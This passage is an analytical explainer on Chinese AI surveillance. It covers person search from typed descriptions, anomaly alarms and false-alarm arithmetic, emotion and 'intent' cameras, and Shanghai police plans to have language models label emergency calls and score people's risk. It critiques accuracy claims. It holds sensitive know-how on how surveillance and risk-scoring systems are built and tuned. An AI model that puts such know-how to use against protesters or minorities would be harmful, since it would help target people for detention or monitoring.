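All the published accuracy figures for Guanlan come from Hikvision. In September 2026 the company said that cameras running the model cut false alarms along fences and other perimeters by 90%, and detected intruders at twice the distance of traditional cameras. It claimed reductions of 70% to 90% for other specialised uses. Hikvision had earlier claimed that its traffic cameras gave 75% fewer false alarms about seatbelts, including belts that are partly hidden or the same colour as the driver's shirt.

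A percentage like this is hard to interpret without the starting point. A camera that used to raise 1,000 false alarms a night would still raise 100 after a 90% cut. These figures also measure alarms, so they don't show how often a typed description finds the right person. The testers at a&s China typed "white van", "puppy" and other phrases and got relevant results in seconds, but they didn't count the mistakes. Xuchang's police set a target of detecting at least 99.5% of people in view and a time limit for searches by picture, but no accuracy target for text search.

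Hikvision also says that AcuSeek blocks improper searches, such as those with discriminatory terms, and keeps a log of every query. The French white paper cites European and Californian privacy law in the same passage, so the filter may not come with the recorders that Chinese police buy.

### How often the right person comes first

Researchers measure this on their own models, not Hikvision's. The most common test is CUHK-PEDES, a collection of 40,206 pictures of 13,003 people with written descriptions. The test portion has 3,074 pictures of 1,000 people. The model ranks these pictures by how well they match a description, and its main score is how often the top picture shows the right person.

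The method in *Harnessing Weak Pair Uncertainty for Text-based Person Search* (2026) ranked a picture of the right person first for 77.88% of the descriptions and in the top ten for 94.57%. *ROGLE* (2026) ranked the right person first for 76.93% on the same test but only 65.20% on RSTPReid, whose makers designed it to resemble real surveillance. The top picture on RSTPReid therefore showed somebody else about one time in three, even though that test has only 200 people to choose from, each filmed by several cameras.

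Such results are useful to an officer willing to look at ten pictures. A real search is harder in some ways, partly because it covers far more pictures. Suppose that one stranger's picture in 100,000 fits a description better than the right picture does. A set of 3,074 pictures would rarely contain one, but a set of ten million would contain about 100, all ranked above the thief's. Officers can reduce the problem by searching only footage from the streets around the theft in the hour after it happened.

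The descriptions are also much longer than what an officer is likely to type. They average 23 words in CUHK-PEDES and 37 in another standard test, ICFG-PEDES, according to *STaG* (2026). "A woman wearing a red hat" has six, and may correctly describe dozens of people in a shopping street. The word "hat" is also ambiguous, since a hood or a cycling helmet may or may not count as one, and the Chinese term for a hard hat, 安全帽, literally means "safety hat". *Towards Robust Text-to-Image Person Retrieval* (2026) rewords a description in several ways to try to make up for what a single wording leaves out.

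The footage may also not show the hat clearly. An umbrella can hide it. Red may look brown under orange street lamps, and many cameras switch to black and white at night, when no model can recover the colour. At a distance, the hat may be too small to make out. Xuchang's police want the software to detect people as small as 15 pixels wide and 25 high, and on a figure that size the hat would be a blur of three or four pixels.

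A model that works well on one set of cameras may also do worse on another. *STaG* adapts a model to new footage without human labels by having software write the descriptions. The researchers told the software not to "imagine any contents that are not in the image", evidently because they had reason to worry that it would.

Events that unfold over time are even harder to find. Someone putting on a red hat and someone taking it off produce much the same pictures in the opposite order. Park, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *ForeSea* that earlier surveillance search tools, including those based on CLIP, captured only shallow attributes, needed a lot of manual filtering and failed at reasoning about time. Their system narrows down the footage by tracking and vector search, then passes the remaining clips to a language model that can process video. It did better than existing systems on questions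 the team wrote for the purpose.

In the case of the man who carried a knife into the bus station, even a perfect search would have helped only after he had used it, because cosine similarity does not predict what a person will do next. Xuchang's police also want to check live video against a sentence continuously and set off an alarm whenever something matches, but somebody has to decide beforehand what to describe.

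## How does a camera decide that behaviour is abnormal?

Surveillance software raises an alarm by comparing what a camera films with something people have supplied, which may be a number, a line drawn on the image, hours of ordinary footage or a written description. These methods catch different things and make different mistakes. Olcott reports that Yaodu, the Sichuan town with 175 cameras, ordered a system to detect "abnormal behaviour", a phrase that could cover any of them.

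### From a moving box to an alarm

Manufacturers don't publish their code, but the four alerts that Olcott describes are older than today's language models, and the usual ways of producing them are well known. As in text search, the software first draws a box around each person or vehicle and follows it from frame to frame. This produces a track, which lists where one person or vehicle has been and when. Most of the remaining processing is simple arithmetic on these tracks.

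For a crowd alert, the software counts the people in an area and divides the total by the area's size to get a density. Sixty people in 200 square metres, for example, make 0.3 per square metre. The alarm goes off if the density stays above a threshold for long enough. In a thin crowd, the software can count the boxes it draws around people. In a dense one, people hide each other, so engineers train a model on photographs in which someone has put a dot on every head, and the model estimates how many heads are in each patch of a new picture.

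Umbrellas and low camera angles lead to undercounts. But many false alarms occur when the count is correct, because people are waiting for a bus or collecting their children from school. ChinaFile's *Cameras and Software* describes officials who wanted cameras in government offices, hospitals, schools and banks to measure "population density" and raise an alarm for "abnormal crowd gathering". A hospital entrance can be packed every weekday morning, so the software also has to compare the count with what is normal there at nine o'clock.

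For unauthorised entry, an installer draws a line across the image, perhaps along the foot of a fence. The software follows the point where each person's feet touch the ground and works out which side of the line it is on. If the line runs from (a₁, a₂) to (b₁, b₂) and the feet are at (p₁, p₂), it calculates:

s = (b₁ − a₁)(p₂ − a₂) − (b₂ − a₂)(p₁ − a₁)

The result, s, is positive on one side of the line and negative on the other. For a line from (0, 0) to (10, 0), a person standing at (4, −1) gives s = −10. A second later they are at (4, 1), where s = +10. The sign has changed and the person passed between the two ends of the line, so they have crossed it and the alarm goes off.

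This rule can't distinguish a burglar from a gardener with a key. Hikvision admits that animals, weather and moving plants also easily set off older perimeter alarms. Pingdingshan Government Procurement's *A 包采购清单及技术参数要求* (2022), a specification from a city in Henan, asked for cameras that would detect blocked fire lanes but ignore basketballs, small dogs and swaying trees. Suppliers had to support this with a report from a recognised testing body. Newer software first checks whether the moving object is a person or a vehicle, which prevents many such mistakes, but it still can't tell whether a person is allowed to be there.

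The software sends a bridge alert when a tracked person stays inside a set zone for longer than a time limit, say three minutes. A one-minute limit will flag anyone who stops to take a few photographs, but by the end of a ten-minute limit a person in despair may already have jumped. Tracking can also fail. When a lorry passes between the camera and the person, the software may treat the figure that reappears as somebody new and restart the timer.

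Dahua, Hikvision's rival, applied a time limit to an object instead of a place. According to Radio Free Asia's *In China, AI cameras alert police when a banner is unfurled*, the company filmed a demonstration in 2020 of software that alerts police when someone has held up a banner for a certain time. The demonstration has since disappeared from Dahua's website. The delay presumably reduces false alarms from people just carrying a banner past, though the software would also react to a banner for a shop opening unless it could read the words.

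To detect erratic driving, the software compares a vehicle's track with the tracks vehicles normally follow on that stretch of road. Some departures, such as driving the wrong way, can be detected with just a fixed rule. To detect weaving, the software can measure how far a car strays from the middle of its lane and how often it changes direction. A driver who swerves around a pothole and then a cyclist can leave much the same track as a drunk driver, and when roadworks close a lane, every car leaves its usual path. According to SecurityInformed, Hikvision claims that its newer models cut false detections by 60% in traffic-incident cameras.

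### Scoring how unusual a clip is

A rule detects only behaviour that somebody anticipated, and few installers will have written one for a man who sets fire to a rubbish bin. Learned anomaly detection is meant to fill this gap. Engineers train a model on footage of normal behaviour, and the software then scores each new clip by how much it differs from that footage.

One common method is to train a model to predict the next frame of a video from the frames before it. Engineers use only ordinary footage, so the model learns to predict people strolling along a pavement but predicts poorly anything that rarely appears in that footage. The software then compares each predicted frame with the real one and uses the size of the error as the score. If a cyclist rides through a pedestrian square, the bicycle appears further along than the model predicted, and the score rises sharply.

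An anomaly score measures rarity rather than danger. In a well-known early test set, filmed on walkways at a Californian university campus, the anomalies are mostly cyclists, skateboarders and small carts. The first snow of winter may also score highly, while a pickpocket who works the same station every day may not, because he looks like any other passenger.

In *Real-World Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos*, Sultani, Chen and Shah (2018) instead trained a model on crimes as well as normal life. They collected 1,900 surveillance videos, totalling 128 hours. Half contained one of 13 kinds of incident, such as a fight, a burglary or a road accident. The collection, called UCF-Crime, has become a standard test. Marking the exact seconds of every incident would have taken too long, so the researchers labelled each training video only as normal or abnormal. Their program cut each video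 into 32 segments, then adjusted the model until the highest-scoring segment of an abnormal video scored above the highest-scoring segment of a normal one. Over many videos, the model learned to pick out the part of the footage that contained the incident.

A vision-language model can describe a clip in words, such as "two men push a third to the ground", and classify it as normal or abnormal. It can also check a clip against a sentence that the user has written. Hikvision's assistant HIKO accepts instructions such as "Alert me when the passageway is blocked", and Hikvision says it attaches a written summary to every alarm. The summary gives an officer more information than a flashing light would. But a model can also describe two friends hugging as a fight, just as fluently, and the officer may be more inclined to believe an alarm that comes with an explanation.

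The wording of the instructions matters a great deal. The small Gemini model that Yao and colleagues tested did badly with general instructions. *VERA* (Ye, Liu and He, 2025) automates the search for better wording. One model answers a set of questions about each training video, and another rewrites the questions when the answers are wrong. The system scored about 87% on UCF-Crime without retraining either model. Huaxin Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the model in *Holmes-VAU* on more than 70,000 written annotations of events in videos, and it scored about 89%.

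### What a score of 89% hides

The 87% and 89% figures are values of the AUC, or "area under the curve", not the share of incidents the system catches. Given one abnormal frame and one normal frame picked at random, a model with an AUC of 89% gives the abnormal frame the higher score 89% of the time. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

The curve plots the share of abnormal frames the model catches against the share of normal frames it wrongly flags, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. A police force can use only the strict end. If it can put up with one false alarm in 10,000 checks, only the first 0.01% of the graph's width is relevant, and that strip can add at most 0.01 percentage points to the AUC. Two models could therefore both score 89% even if, at the threshold the police would use, one caught most incidents and the other caught none.

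Incidents are also more common in UCF-Crime than in real street footage. Of its 290 test videos, 140 contain an incident, while a street camera may go for months without filming one. The videos come from the internet, where people are more likely to post a dramatic robbery than a blurred scuffle at the edge of the picture.

Sultani and colleagues also published their model's false alarm rate, which would be more useful to a police force. With the threshold set halfway up the scale, the model wrongly flagged 1.9% of normal footage, less than the older methods they compared it with. Newer models may well do better, but on a city's cameras even a much smaller percentage produces a lot of false alarms.

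### The arithmetic of false alarms

In a hypothetical city with 10,000 cameras, software checks one clip from each camera every minute, or 10,000 × 1,440 = 14.4 million clips a day. Twenty of those clips show a real incident. The software catches 90% of them and raises one false alarm per 10,000 checks. These figures are illustrative, not measurements of any Chinese system. The assumed false-alarm rate is 190 times lower than Sultani and colleagues' 1.9%.

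True alerts: 20 × 0.9 = 18

False alerts: 14,400,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1,440

Precision: 18 ÷ (18 + 1,440) ≈ 1.2%

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. In this city, officers would get an alert about once a minute, day and night, and 80 out of every 81 would be false. An officer who checked 50 alerts would more likely than not find no real incident. If each alert took two minutes to check, checking them all would fill about six eight-hour shifts a day. That may still be worthwhile for the police, since six officers could never watch 10,000 screens, but the alerts are a poor basis for sending a patrol car each time.

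The precision is so low because incidents are rare, which statisticians call a low base rate. Catching all 20 incidents instead of 18 would raise precision only to 1.4%. For half of the alerts to be right, the software would have to raise no more than one false alarm in 800,000 checks.

Engineers can get closer to this with a second, slower model that examines only the clips the first one flags. A vision-language model suits the job. Running one on all 14.4 million clips a day would be expensive, but running it on the 1,458 flagged clips is manageable. Assume, again for illustration, that the second model removes 95% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the true ones.

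True alerts: 18 × 0.95 = 17.1

False alerts: 1,440 × 0.05 = 72

Precision: 17.1 ÷ (17.1 + 72) ≈ 19%

Officers now get an alert about every 16 minutes, and nearly one in five is real. The second stage causes them to miss about one more incident a day. If these assumptions are roughly right, filtering false alarms may be the most useful thing a language model can do for a camera network, though it involves no prediction.

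The weak point is the assumption that the second model makes different mistakes from the first. If the first model mistakes two boys play-fighting for an assault, the second may too. If the second model removed only half of the false alarms, precision would be 2.3%. Hikvision's claim of 90% fewer false alarms, applied to the first model alone, would give a precision of 11% if the software still caught the same incidents. But the company made that claim about perimeters, where a person is fairly easy to notice on the empty ground beside a fence and harder to miss than on a shopping street.

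In practice, alarms also come in clusters. A flag flapping in front of a lens can set off the same alarm every minute. A few badly placed cameras may therefore cause many of the false alarms, and officers can move those cameras or mute their alarms. Hikvision says its newer cameras produce half as many repeated alarms about the same target. The software can also get several chances to detect a real incident. If it checks once a minute, a five-minute fight gives it five chances.

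Police usually answer worries about false alarms by pointing to human review. Hong Kong's camera network gained AI functions, including crowd monitoring, in November 2026 (CNA, *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network*, 2026). *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security* (Zhao, 2026) reports that the city's police said officers would assess anything the system flagged before taking further action. How much protection this review gives depends on how many alerts each officer must check and whether the officer still expects any of them to be real.

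### Who sets the threshold?

In 2023 Zhangjiang, a town in Shanghai's Pudong district, sought a platform that would "monitor crowd gatherings in real time and trigger alarms". The procurement document did not specify what kind of gathering would merit an alarm, according to *The party's AI*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025).

The town government wanted the platform for managing its streets, so this was not a police tender. Baidu, a Chinese search and AI company, won the contract to build it. Officials also wanted the platform to find illegally parked cars, street vendors and badly parked shared bicycles. But it can send its alarms to Pudong's "City Brain", the district's operations centre, and a Shanghai news outlet reported in 2019 that the City Brain shared more than 8,000 video channels with the police.

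Zhangjiang had 2,300 video sources. At one check a minute and the same illustrative rate of one false alarm in 10,000, they would produce about 330 false alarms a day for a single town. That number would depend heavily on the alarm threshold, which would also indicate the alarm's purpose. Crowd-safety engineers generally begin to worry about crushing at around four or five people per square metre, or 800 to 1,000 people in the 200-square-metre square. An alarm set to go off at 30 people would not help prevent a crush, but it could alert officials early to a protest.

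Shanghai has good reason to want the safety alarm. At the celebrations for the start of 2015, 36 people died in a crush at a staircase on the Bund, the city's riverfront (Zheng, *Happy Lunar New Year*). Police in Huangpu district, which includes the Bund, say they can respond to live crowd data on a busy holiday by dispersing people, holding them back or making everyone walk in one direction (Zhou, 2021, *Smart tech providing safer streets in Shanghai*), and all of these measures would also work on demonstrators.

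The city's districts are still buying such systems. In 2025, Pudong's Development and Reform Commission approved a new city-management system that includes AI video analysis. Yangpu district's city-management centre invited bids until August 2026 for software to analyse the flow of people at important venues.

A threshold may be missing for an innocent reason, since a metro station needs a different number from a village square and the supplier can set each one during installation. But because the threshold is adjustable, officials can later turn a safety alarm into a protest alarm by changing a setting, without a new purchase that would leave a public record.

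Some buyers spell out what they consider abnormal. IPVM's *Uyghur Students Targeted In PRC Police "Anti-Terrorism" Project* describes a tender from Hangzhou for a system that would alert police to the "abnormal behaviors" of certain groups, including Uyghur university students. These behaviours included "unusual" purchases, gatherings at religious sites and "abnormal" use of VPNs, which people in China use to get around internet censorship. A camera would be little help in detecting most of these, and none of them is necessarily rare or dangerous. A student who goes to pray every week is behaving normally by any statistical measure, and counts as abnormal only because the police chose to define the behaviour that way.

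### From behaviour to intention

Some suppliers now imply that their systems can read intentions, which Minxin Pei complained the old network could not do. Sims, writing in the trade magazine *Security Matters*, describes Hikvision's Guanlan models as "assessing behaviour, relationships and intent within a scene". In September 2026, the Chinese company Nexwise showed a robot dog at a police technology fair in Lianyungang, in eastern China. Nexwise had trained it to respond by itself to more than 200 scenarios, including suspicious or hostile behaviour. The robot fires a net at anyone who raises a knife in front of it, according to *How to catch a baddie* (Tay, 2026).

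The robot only has to detect a raised knife, which any bystander would recognise as a sign of an attack. It might also net a street vendor who was slicing a melon, a more serious false alarm than a beep in a control room. The man who walked into the bus station with a knife in his bag gave no such sign. If he queued like everyone else, his track would look like theirs, and no model can separate two people whose pictures don't differ in any relevant way. Perhaps he sweated, hesitated and kept a hand on his bag. A model could detect that, but a commuter with a new laptop and a late train might do the same.

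To show that a system can detect intentions, a supplier would have to record the system's predictions before anything happened and then find out what people went on to do, including those it had classified as harmless. This is very difficult because attacks are rare. If a station had one stabbing in ten years, software that raised only ten false alarms a day would flag about 36,500 innocent people in that time, whether or not it also flagged the attacker.

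The United States tried something similar with human observers. From 2007 its Transportation Security Administration spent about $900 million training and paying airport officers to look for passengers whose stress, fear or deception might point to a threat. In a 2013 review of the programme, *TSA Should Limit Future Funding for Behavior Detection Activities*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, cited analyses covering more than 400 studies over 60 years. They found that people could identify deception from behaviour no better than chance, or only slightly better. Software may notice movements that a person would miss, but that would help only if some of those movements were reliably connected with bad intentions, and the studies give little reason to expect that.

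### Pulse, face and motive

Several companies at the Beijing police equipment fair in June 2026 were looking for such signs under the skin. According to Zhang, Tiandy's vital-signs camera measures up to six people at a time in about ten seconds and highlights abnormal readings in yellow or red. The basic idea is sound, at least for the pulse, because each heartbeat slightly changes the amount of blood in the skin and therefore the light it reflects. A good camera can record that change.

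Anhui Wuyu Security Technology, a company from Hefei, measures the same reflections at several wavelengths and combines the results with its own algorithms to assess a person's mental health, emotional state, character and integrity. Lianxin Technology claims in its brochure that after a person looks into the camera for eight to 12 seconds, a language model can assess their personality, their "core motivations" and their risk of committing a crime.

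Inferring a motive from reflected light takes several steps, each less reliable than the last. A camera may measure a pulse correctly, but fear, anger, strong tea or a flight of stairs can all quicken it. Tiandy recommends its camera for the waiting areas of interrogation rooms, where innocent people also have good reason to be nervous. Even if the software correctly identified fear, it could not distinguish a guilty person's fear that the police will find evidence from an innocent person's fear that they won't believe him.

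Facial expressions are not much better evidence. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed more than 1,000 papers and found that people express the same emotion differently depending on the person, situation and culture, and that the same expression can accompany different emotions. Barrett told the technology site The Verge that people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry. People also scowl when they are concentrating, so software that recognises scowls very well can still be bad at recognising anger.

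A model trained on enough faces might find patterns that psychologists have missed, but it can learn to predict crime only if its makers know which people in the sample later committed one. Lianxin says it based its model on 80 million human samples, but Zhang reports no such follow-up, nor an error rate for any judgement about motive or crime. If the examples of criminals came from police photographs, the model may have learned to recognise the effects of a night in custody. Lianxin also points out that it has registered the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, but registration is no evidence that the model can identify a person's motive.

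Police stations and prisons use these products despite such doubts. Lianxin says more than 30 police stations use its system. Anhui Wuyu says it has customers in state and public security agencies, border inspection stations and anti-corruption bodies in more than 20 provinces and cities, and that institutions from the military to kindergartens have used its equipment to screen potential workers. Dang had already reported, in *AI-enabled ‘covert’ detention monitoring cameras, drone disrupters headline China police gear fair*, on a system shown at an earlier fair in Beijing that monitors detainees' vital signs, facial expressions and risk of suicide.

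At Panyu Prison in Guangzhou, a facial-recognition roll call flagged prisoners who seemed angry, and a prison psychologist would then step in. A prisoner may have good reason to be angry, such as bad news from home. A compulsory drug rehabilitation centre in Wuhan announced a system that gives real-time warnings of "abnormal emotional fluctuations". Ryan and colleagues, who describe both systems, worry that such institutions may punish people for what they appear to feel, regardless of what they have done.

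Some uses of the same equipment are much easier to defend. A camera that detects a failing pulse could save a detainee's life. Tiandy's product can also flag officers who leave a detainee unattended or interrogate a suspect without a colleague present, which only requires the software to count the people in a room.

Lianxin wants police to use its risk level when they decide whether to detain a suspect. A mistaken risk level could lead them to detain someone needlessly, which is more serious than sending a patrol officer on a short walk to check on someone on a bridge. The company's brochure also says officers' interrogation and investigative skills are getting "weaker". If so, the officers who most need the software's help are also the least likely to notice its mistakes.

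## How do language models turn emergency calls into lists of risky people and places?

Shanghai's police want language models to read all the reports people phone in and pick out the people and places most likely to cause trouble, according to an undated tender titled *人工智能+全量警情子系统建设项目* (roughly, "AI plus all police calls subsystem"). Callers often say what they are afraid of, what they want, or what they are about to do, none of which a camera can film. Olcott's article is about cameras and doesn't cover this kind of software, which comes closer to predicting what someone will do than the products she describes.

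China's police emergency number is 110. Qi Yanjun, a vice-minister of public security, told a press conference in July 2026 that forces across the country are building a "smart 110", which he described as using computing power in place of manpower, according to 何 (2026), in *110报警服务台40年蝶变*. For example, under the Shanghai plan, a robot would answer calls from people whose way is blocked by a parked car, which are common and tie up a lot of operators. It would ask for the number plate, look up the owner and text them. The police want it to handle at least 100 such calls a day, in an average of two minutes or less.

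The more ambitious part concerns everyone else who calls. Chinese police already keep lists of "key persons", their term for categories of people singled out for special monitoring. Minxin Pei complained that the old network could not foresee threats from anyone not on these lists. Emergency calls could help with this, because a person can come up in a call without being on any list.

### One call, from the phone to the district

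The tender contains no sample call, so this one is invented. Chen, a plasterer, phones 110 at ten at night. He says that his boss, Wu, owes him four months' wages, that he has called before and nobody helped, and that if the money isn't there by Friday he will make Wu regret it.

Equipment at the call centre transcribes the conversation while Chen is still talking, and separates his words from the operator's. The police want the parked-car robot to recognise at least 92% of Mandarin speech correctly over a phone line. They give no figure for other calls, or for Shanghainese, which many older residents speak. If 92% means 92 characters in every 100, a conversation of 500 characters would contain about 40 wrong ones. Most would do no harm, but a mistake in the tone of one syllable could turn 我要看他 (*wǒ yào kàn tā*, "I'm going to see him") into 我要砍他 (*wǒ yào kǎn tā*, "I'm going to hack at him").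 Software can usually choose the right word from the context, but context may not help here, because a man with unpaid wages might say either.

A language model then extracts the facts, using separate prompts, or written instructions, for people's identities, their roles in the incident, addresses, organisations and vehicles. The model should extract two names, a building site and a company from Chen's call, and record that Chen is the caller and Wu is the person he is complaining about. If it swaps their roles, it will attribute Chen's threat to Wu.

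The model then labels the call by comparing its full text with the definition of each label and deciding which ones fit. Chen's call is clearly about unpaid wages. It may also be a threat, depending on whether "regret it" means he plans to beat Wu up or take him to court.

The system then searches the previous 180 days of reports for Chen. It uses tables that link people and phone numbers to incidents, and the model's summaries, to identify which reports belong to the same dispute. Suppose it finds three earlier calls from Chen about his wages, and one from Wu, who complained that Chen was drunk and shouting outside his office. Different operators probably took these calls and may not have known about the others, so linking the reports is useful whether or not Chen is dangerous.

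If Chen's score is high enough, the model writes a "personal risk profile report" that summarises the merged calls. The software also draws a graph of the conflicts between people who appear in such reports. The profile goes through the police command system to a district bureau, whose officers are supposed to check and deal with it.

The tender doesn't specify what dealing with it involves, so officers could press Wu to pay or warn Chen to stop calling. Repeated calls like Chen's can bring the caller help. In June 2025 a worker from the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang phoned the Beijing police several times about his wages. The 110 centre passed the information to the city's public service hotline and a local centre for settling disputes, and the problem was resolved, as 何 reports. The ministry presents this as a success for co-operation between agencies, and the account mentions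 no language model.

The same process produces reports on places, such as a bar that is often mentioned in calls about fights. The police want models for 13 kinds of important or complicated venue. They also want an "untargeted" search for words that are new or suddenly common in calls across the city. If 40 people in two days mentioned the same chain of gyms, the software could detect that the chain had closed and kept their membership fees, even though nobody had told it to look for gyms.

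### Sixteen labels

The police want eight labels for calls and eight for people. Their list of prompts contains eight of each:

| Labels for calls | Labels for people |
|---|---|
| Threats | People threatening revenge |
| Wage claims | Suspected risky people |
| Domestic violence | "Potential problem teenagers" |
| Fraud | Elderly people without help |
| Severe weather | People who should have registered with the police but haven't |
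| Calls involving risky people | "Professional profit-seekers" |
| First-category concerns | Heavy drinkers |
| Second-category concerns | Gamblers |

The first category is evidently suicide, although the tender does not use the word. It has 11 subtypes by cause, including physical illness, and seven by method, including jumping from buildings and bridges. The second category has seven subtypes, but the police name only one, "individual extreme" acts. This official term for violence by people acting alone would cover an attack like the one in Zhuhai. Other topics are more routine, such as 15 kinds of fraud, missing children, and noise from people who livestream at home.

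The labels for people cover those who may be dangerous, those who need help and those who are merely a nuisance to officials. An elderly person without help, for example, isn't a threat. The "professional profit-seekers" are probably people who make a living from compensation claims. An unregistered resident may simply have moved house and not done the paperwork.

The label "wage claims" applies to calls, so Chen would not automatically be labelled a "wage claimant", though he could be labelled a "heavy drinker". This may not protect him much, because later steps link each call to the people in it.

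Officers can create a label without a programmer. They type in a subject, the system drafts rules for recognising it, and they edit the rules in ordinary language. The model then tries the rules on a small number of calls, which provide examples that fit the label and examples that don't. The police could therefore start looking for a new kind of caller without buying anything.

Language models have an advantage over the keyword searches that police could run before. A caller who says "I won't be a burden to my daughter much longer" may be suicidal, but a search for words like "kill" or "jump" would miss the call. Shanghai's police want the software to recognise "deep emotional tendencies" that people don't express directly. It is hard to check whether the model gets these right, because an officer can compare an address with a map but has no similar record of what a caller was feeling.

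### What goes into the score

The score has four parts: frequency, behaviour, cause and personal traits. Frequency is how often a person or place comes up, and behaviour is what someone did or threatened to do. Cause is the reason for the trouble, which the police divide into six kinds. The police also set the thresholds at which points rise, but the tender doesn't list the thresholds or the points.

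The simplest way to combine the parts is to add them up:

Score = frequency + behaviour + cause + traits

Here is how that might work for Chen. All the numbers are invented.

| Part | What the system found | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Four calls in 180 days | 20 out of 30 |
| Behaviour | A threat to make Wu "regret it" | 25 out of 30 |
| Cause | Four months' unpaid wages | 15 out of 20 |
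| Traits | Heavy drinker, according to Wu | 10 out of 20 |
| **Total** | | **70 out of 100** |

If the threshold is 65, the complaint from the man who owes Chen money puts Chen on the list, and the district bureau gets a report on him. If the model instead classifies Chen's threat as a threat to sue, it gives him five points for behaviour rather than 25, so his score falls to 50 and no report goes out. There is also no report if the model doesn't count Wu's remark about drinking, because Chen's score is then 60.

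Another problem is that Chen's frequency points measure how badly the authorities have handled his dispute. He called four times because the first three calls didn't get Wu to pay his wages. His repeated calls are a good reason to send a mediator, but weak evidence that he will attack anyone. The same is true of a woman who keeps reporting a violent husband, if the system counts her calls without taking into account that she is the victim.

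People who are never mentioned in a call get no score. A system like Shanghai's could have flagged the Zhuhai driver only if someone had reported his quarrel with his former wife over their divorce, and even then the report would have looked much like thousands of others.

### Two models and 1,000 analyses a day

The police plan to use at least two sizes of model, one with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and one with around 100 billion. They plan to train the smaller model on examples from the labelling trials. They propose to store each of the larger model's parameters in one byte, which would take about 100 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model's parameters would take about 7 gigabytes if stored the same way. The tender doesn't specify how the two models divide the work, but the smaller one will probably do most of the routine labelling, because the police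 want to process a single call in one second or less and the larger model can take up to 1.8 seconds to answer.

The models need a context window, the amount of text they can take in at once, of 32,000 tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often one or two Chinese characters. The police want the window to hold ten call records averaging 500 characters each, or 5,000 characters in total, which leaves room for the labelling rules and an answer of up to 4,096 tokens. Chen's four calls would fit easily. A person who phoned every day for 180 days would produce 90,000 characters, too much for the window, so the model would have to work from summaries and could lose details that explained why the person kept phoning.

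Most of the performance targets are about speed and reliability. The system has to handle ten queries a second, with bursts of up to 20 at once, and the model service must be available at least 98% of the time. The police also expect at least 1,500 uses a month and 80% accuracy in processing the text they collect for the models.

A system could write fluent reports about the wrong people and still meet every numerical target, because none of the targets measures whether the labels are right or whether the people it flags later harm anyone. Before release, each program that applies labels must go through several rounds of testing until it "meets expectations", but the police don't define these expectations.

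The police target of at least 1,000 call analyses a day, or about 60 for each of Shanghai's 16 districts, could even encourage this. Not every analysis will be about a person or go to a district bureau, but the minimum stays the same even in a quiet week. Since serious violence is rare, most people on such a list would be false alarms, as with camera alerts.

### Scores that learn from past cases

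The Shanghai police also want to rank people without a language model. *智慧刑侦实战应用系统(2026年升级改造)*, their requirements for upgrading their criminal-investigation software in 2026, describes a screening that runs twice a month. The police call it "GJ" screening without spelling out the letters, just as they write "GA" for 公安 (public security). GJ may stand for 个极, short for "individual extreme", since they list preventing "individual extreme" crimes among their aims.

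The screening starts with a large pool of people and more than 30 kinds of data. A program called XGBoost gives each person a score. It builds a series of small decision trees, each of which sorts people by a few yes-or-no questions, and fits each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. It then adds up the trees' results to get each person's score. Everyone who scores above a threshold goes into a second pool, which the police want to limit to tens of thousands of people.

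Officers then request more data about these people from other departments. A second model, a spatiotemporal graph network, analyses how people, places and events are connected and how those connections change over time, then sorts the people into high and low risk. Staff review the results and send them to local police stations, which check the details, add information and send the results back through three levels of approval. Stations can also suggest people they already know about. An on-screen arrow shows whether someone's risk level has gone up or down since the last round.

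In the calls system, officers choose how many points a threat is worth. Anyone who saw the rules could argue with them, but there is no particular reason to think the numbers are right. The main difference with XGBoost is that it learns its numbers from past cases. Those numbers should be better supported, provided that the cases are good evidence, but they are much harder to interpret. A high score may come from a combination of 50 small details, none of which looks suspicious by itself.

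The investigators also plan to use the models to score people from past cases and compare the scores with what happened, which the calls tender does not require. This test could show how many past offenders the software would have found, but it would be weak evidence if the training data included those cases. The investigators would also need to know how many harmless people scored as high.

Fraud is an easier target for this approach. The national fraud models that Ji describes can send warnings to local officers, who try to stop a potential victim from transferring money. Shanghai's investigators want to identify people who are likely to fall for scams. Scams are far more common than stabbings, so there are more cases to learn from. An officer can also check a warning by asking the person about the call they have just had, which takes only a few minutes of their time if the warning was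 wrong.

### Huawei's chain of events, DeepSeek and iFlytek

Zhang Zhenbo of Huawei and Cai Bin of the Guangdong provincial police propose a more elaborate use of language models in *基于大模型的公安智能预警系统研究与应用* (2026), a paper on early warning for public security. Their model combines database records with written text and analyses events as a chain, so their order matters, unlike in a system that only adds up points. A man who threatens his boss and is then paid his wages has probably calmed down, but if he makes the threat after his boss refuses to pay, the dispute may be getting worse.

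Zhang and Cai also use contrastive learning, the method that teaches an image search model to match a picture of a red hat with the words "red hat". They intend it to teach their model to separate cases that look similar but carry different risks. For example, "I'll kill you" might come from a teenager arguing about a video game, or from a man who has just found out where his former wife lives. In their abstract, Zhang and Cai claim better accuracy, speed and interpretability than traditional methods, but give no figures and don't explain what counted as a correct warning.

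Interest in such systems grew in 2025. That January, DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, released its R1 model with weights anyone could download. Many Chinese authorities, including police bureaux, announced systems based on DeepSeek's models. Downloadable models suit the police because they can run them on their own servers without sending case files to an outside company. Shanghai's police want the calls system to run entirely inside the police network. They don't name a model, though seven billion parameters is a common size, and DeepSeek released a model of about that size alongside R1. An announcement that a bureau has "deployed DeepSeek" is weak evidence that it predicts behaviour, because officers can use the same model to draft letters or look up regulations.

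Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that iFlytek, a speech recognition company from Hefei, was helping the authorities develop a pilot system to pick out particular people's voices in phone conversations. That kind of analysis finds known speakers, whereas a language model can flag a stranger because of what they say on a call, so the accuracy of the transcript matters more.

Other parts of the Shanghai police are buying related software. In June 2026 Pudong's police invited bids for a "digital early-warning and control system", and police in Minhang district want one to coordinate AI agents. The city's traffic police (上海市公安局交通管理总队) hope to use AI to analyse and predict accidents, according to their *公安交通执法管理系统（2026年升级改造）*. A city-wide label centre is meant to label police data automatically so that officers can profile people and sort them into groups. It is unclear whether labels from emergency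 calls will end up there. If they do, "heavy drinker" could appear on Chen's record long after he got his wages, and an officer reading it might not know that the label came from Wu. The centre's plan does include rules for updating and deleting labels.

### How often do language models get police work wrong?

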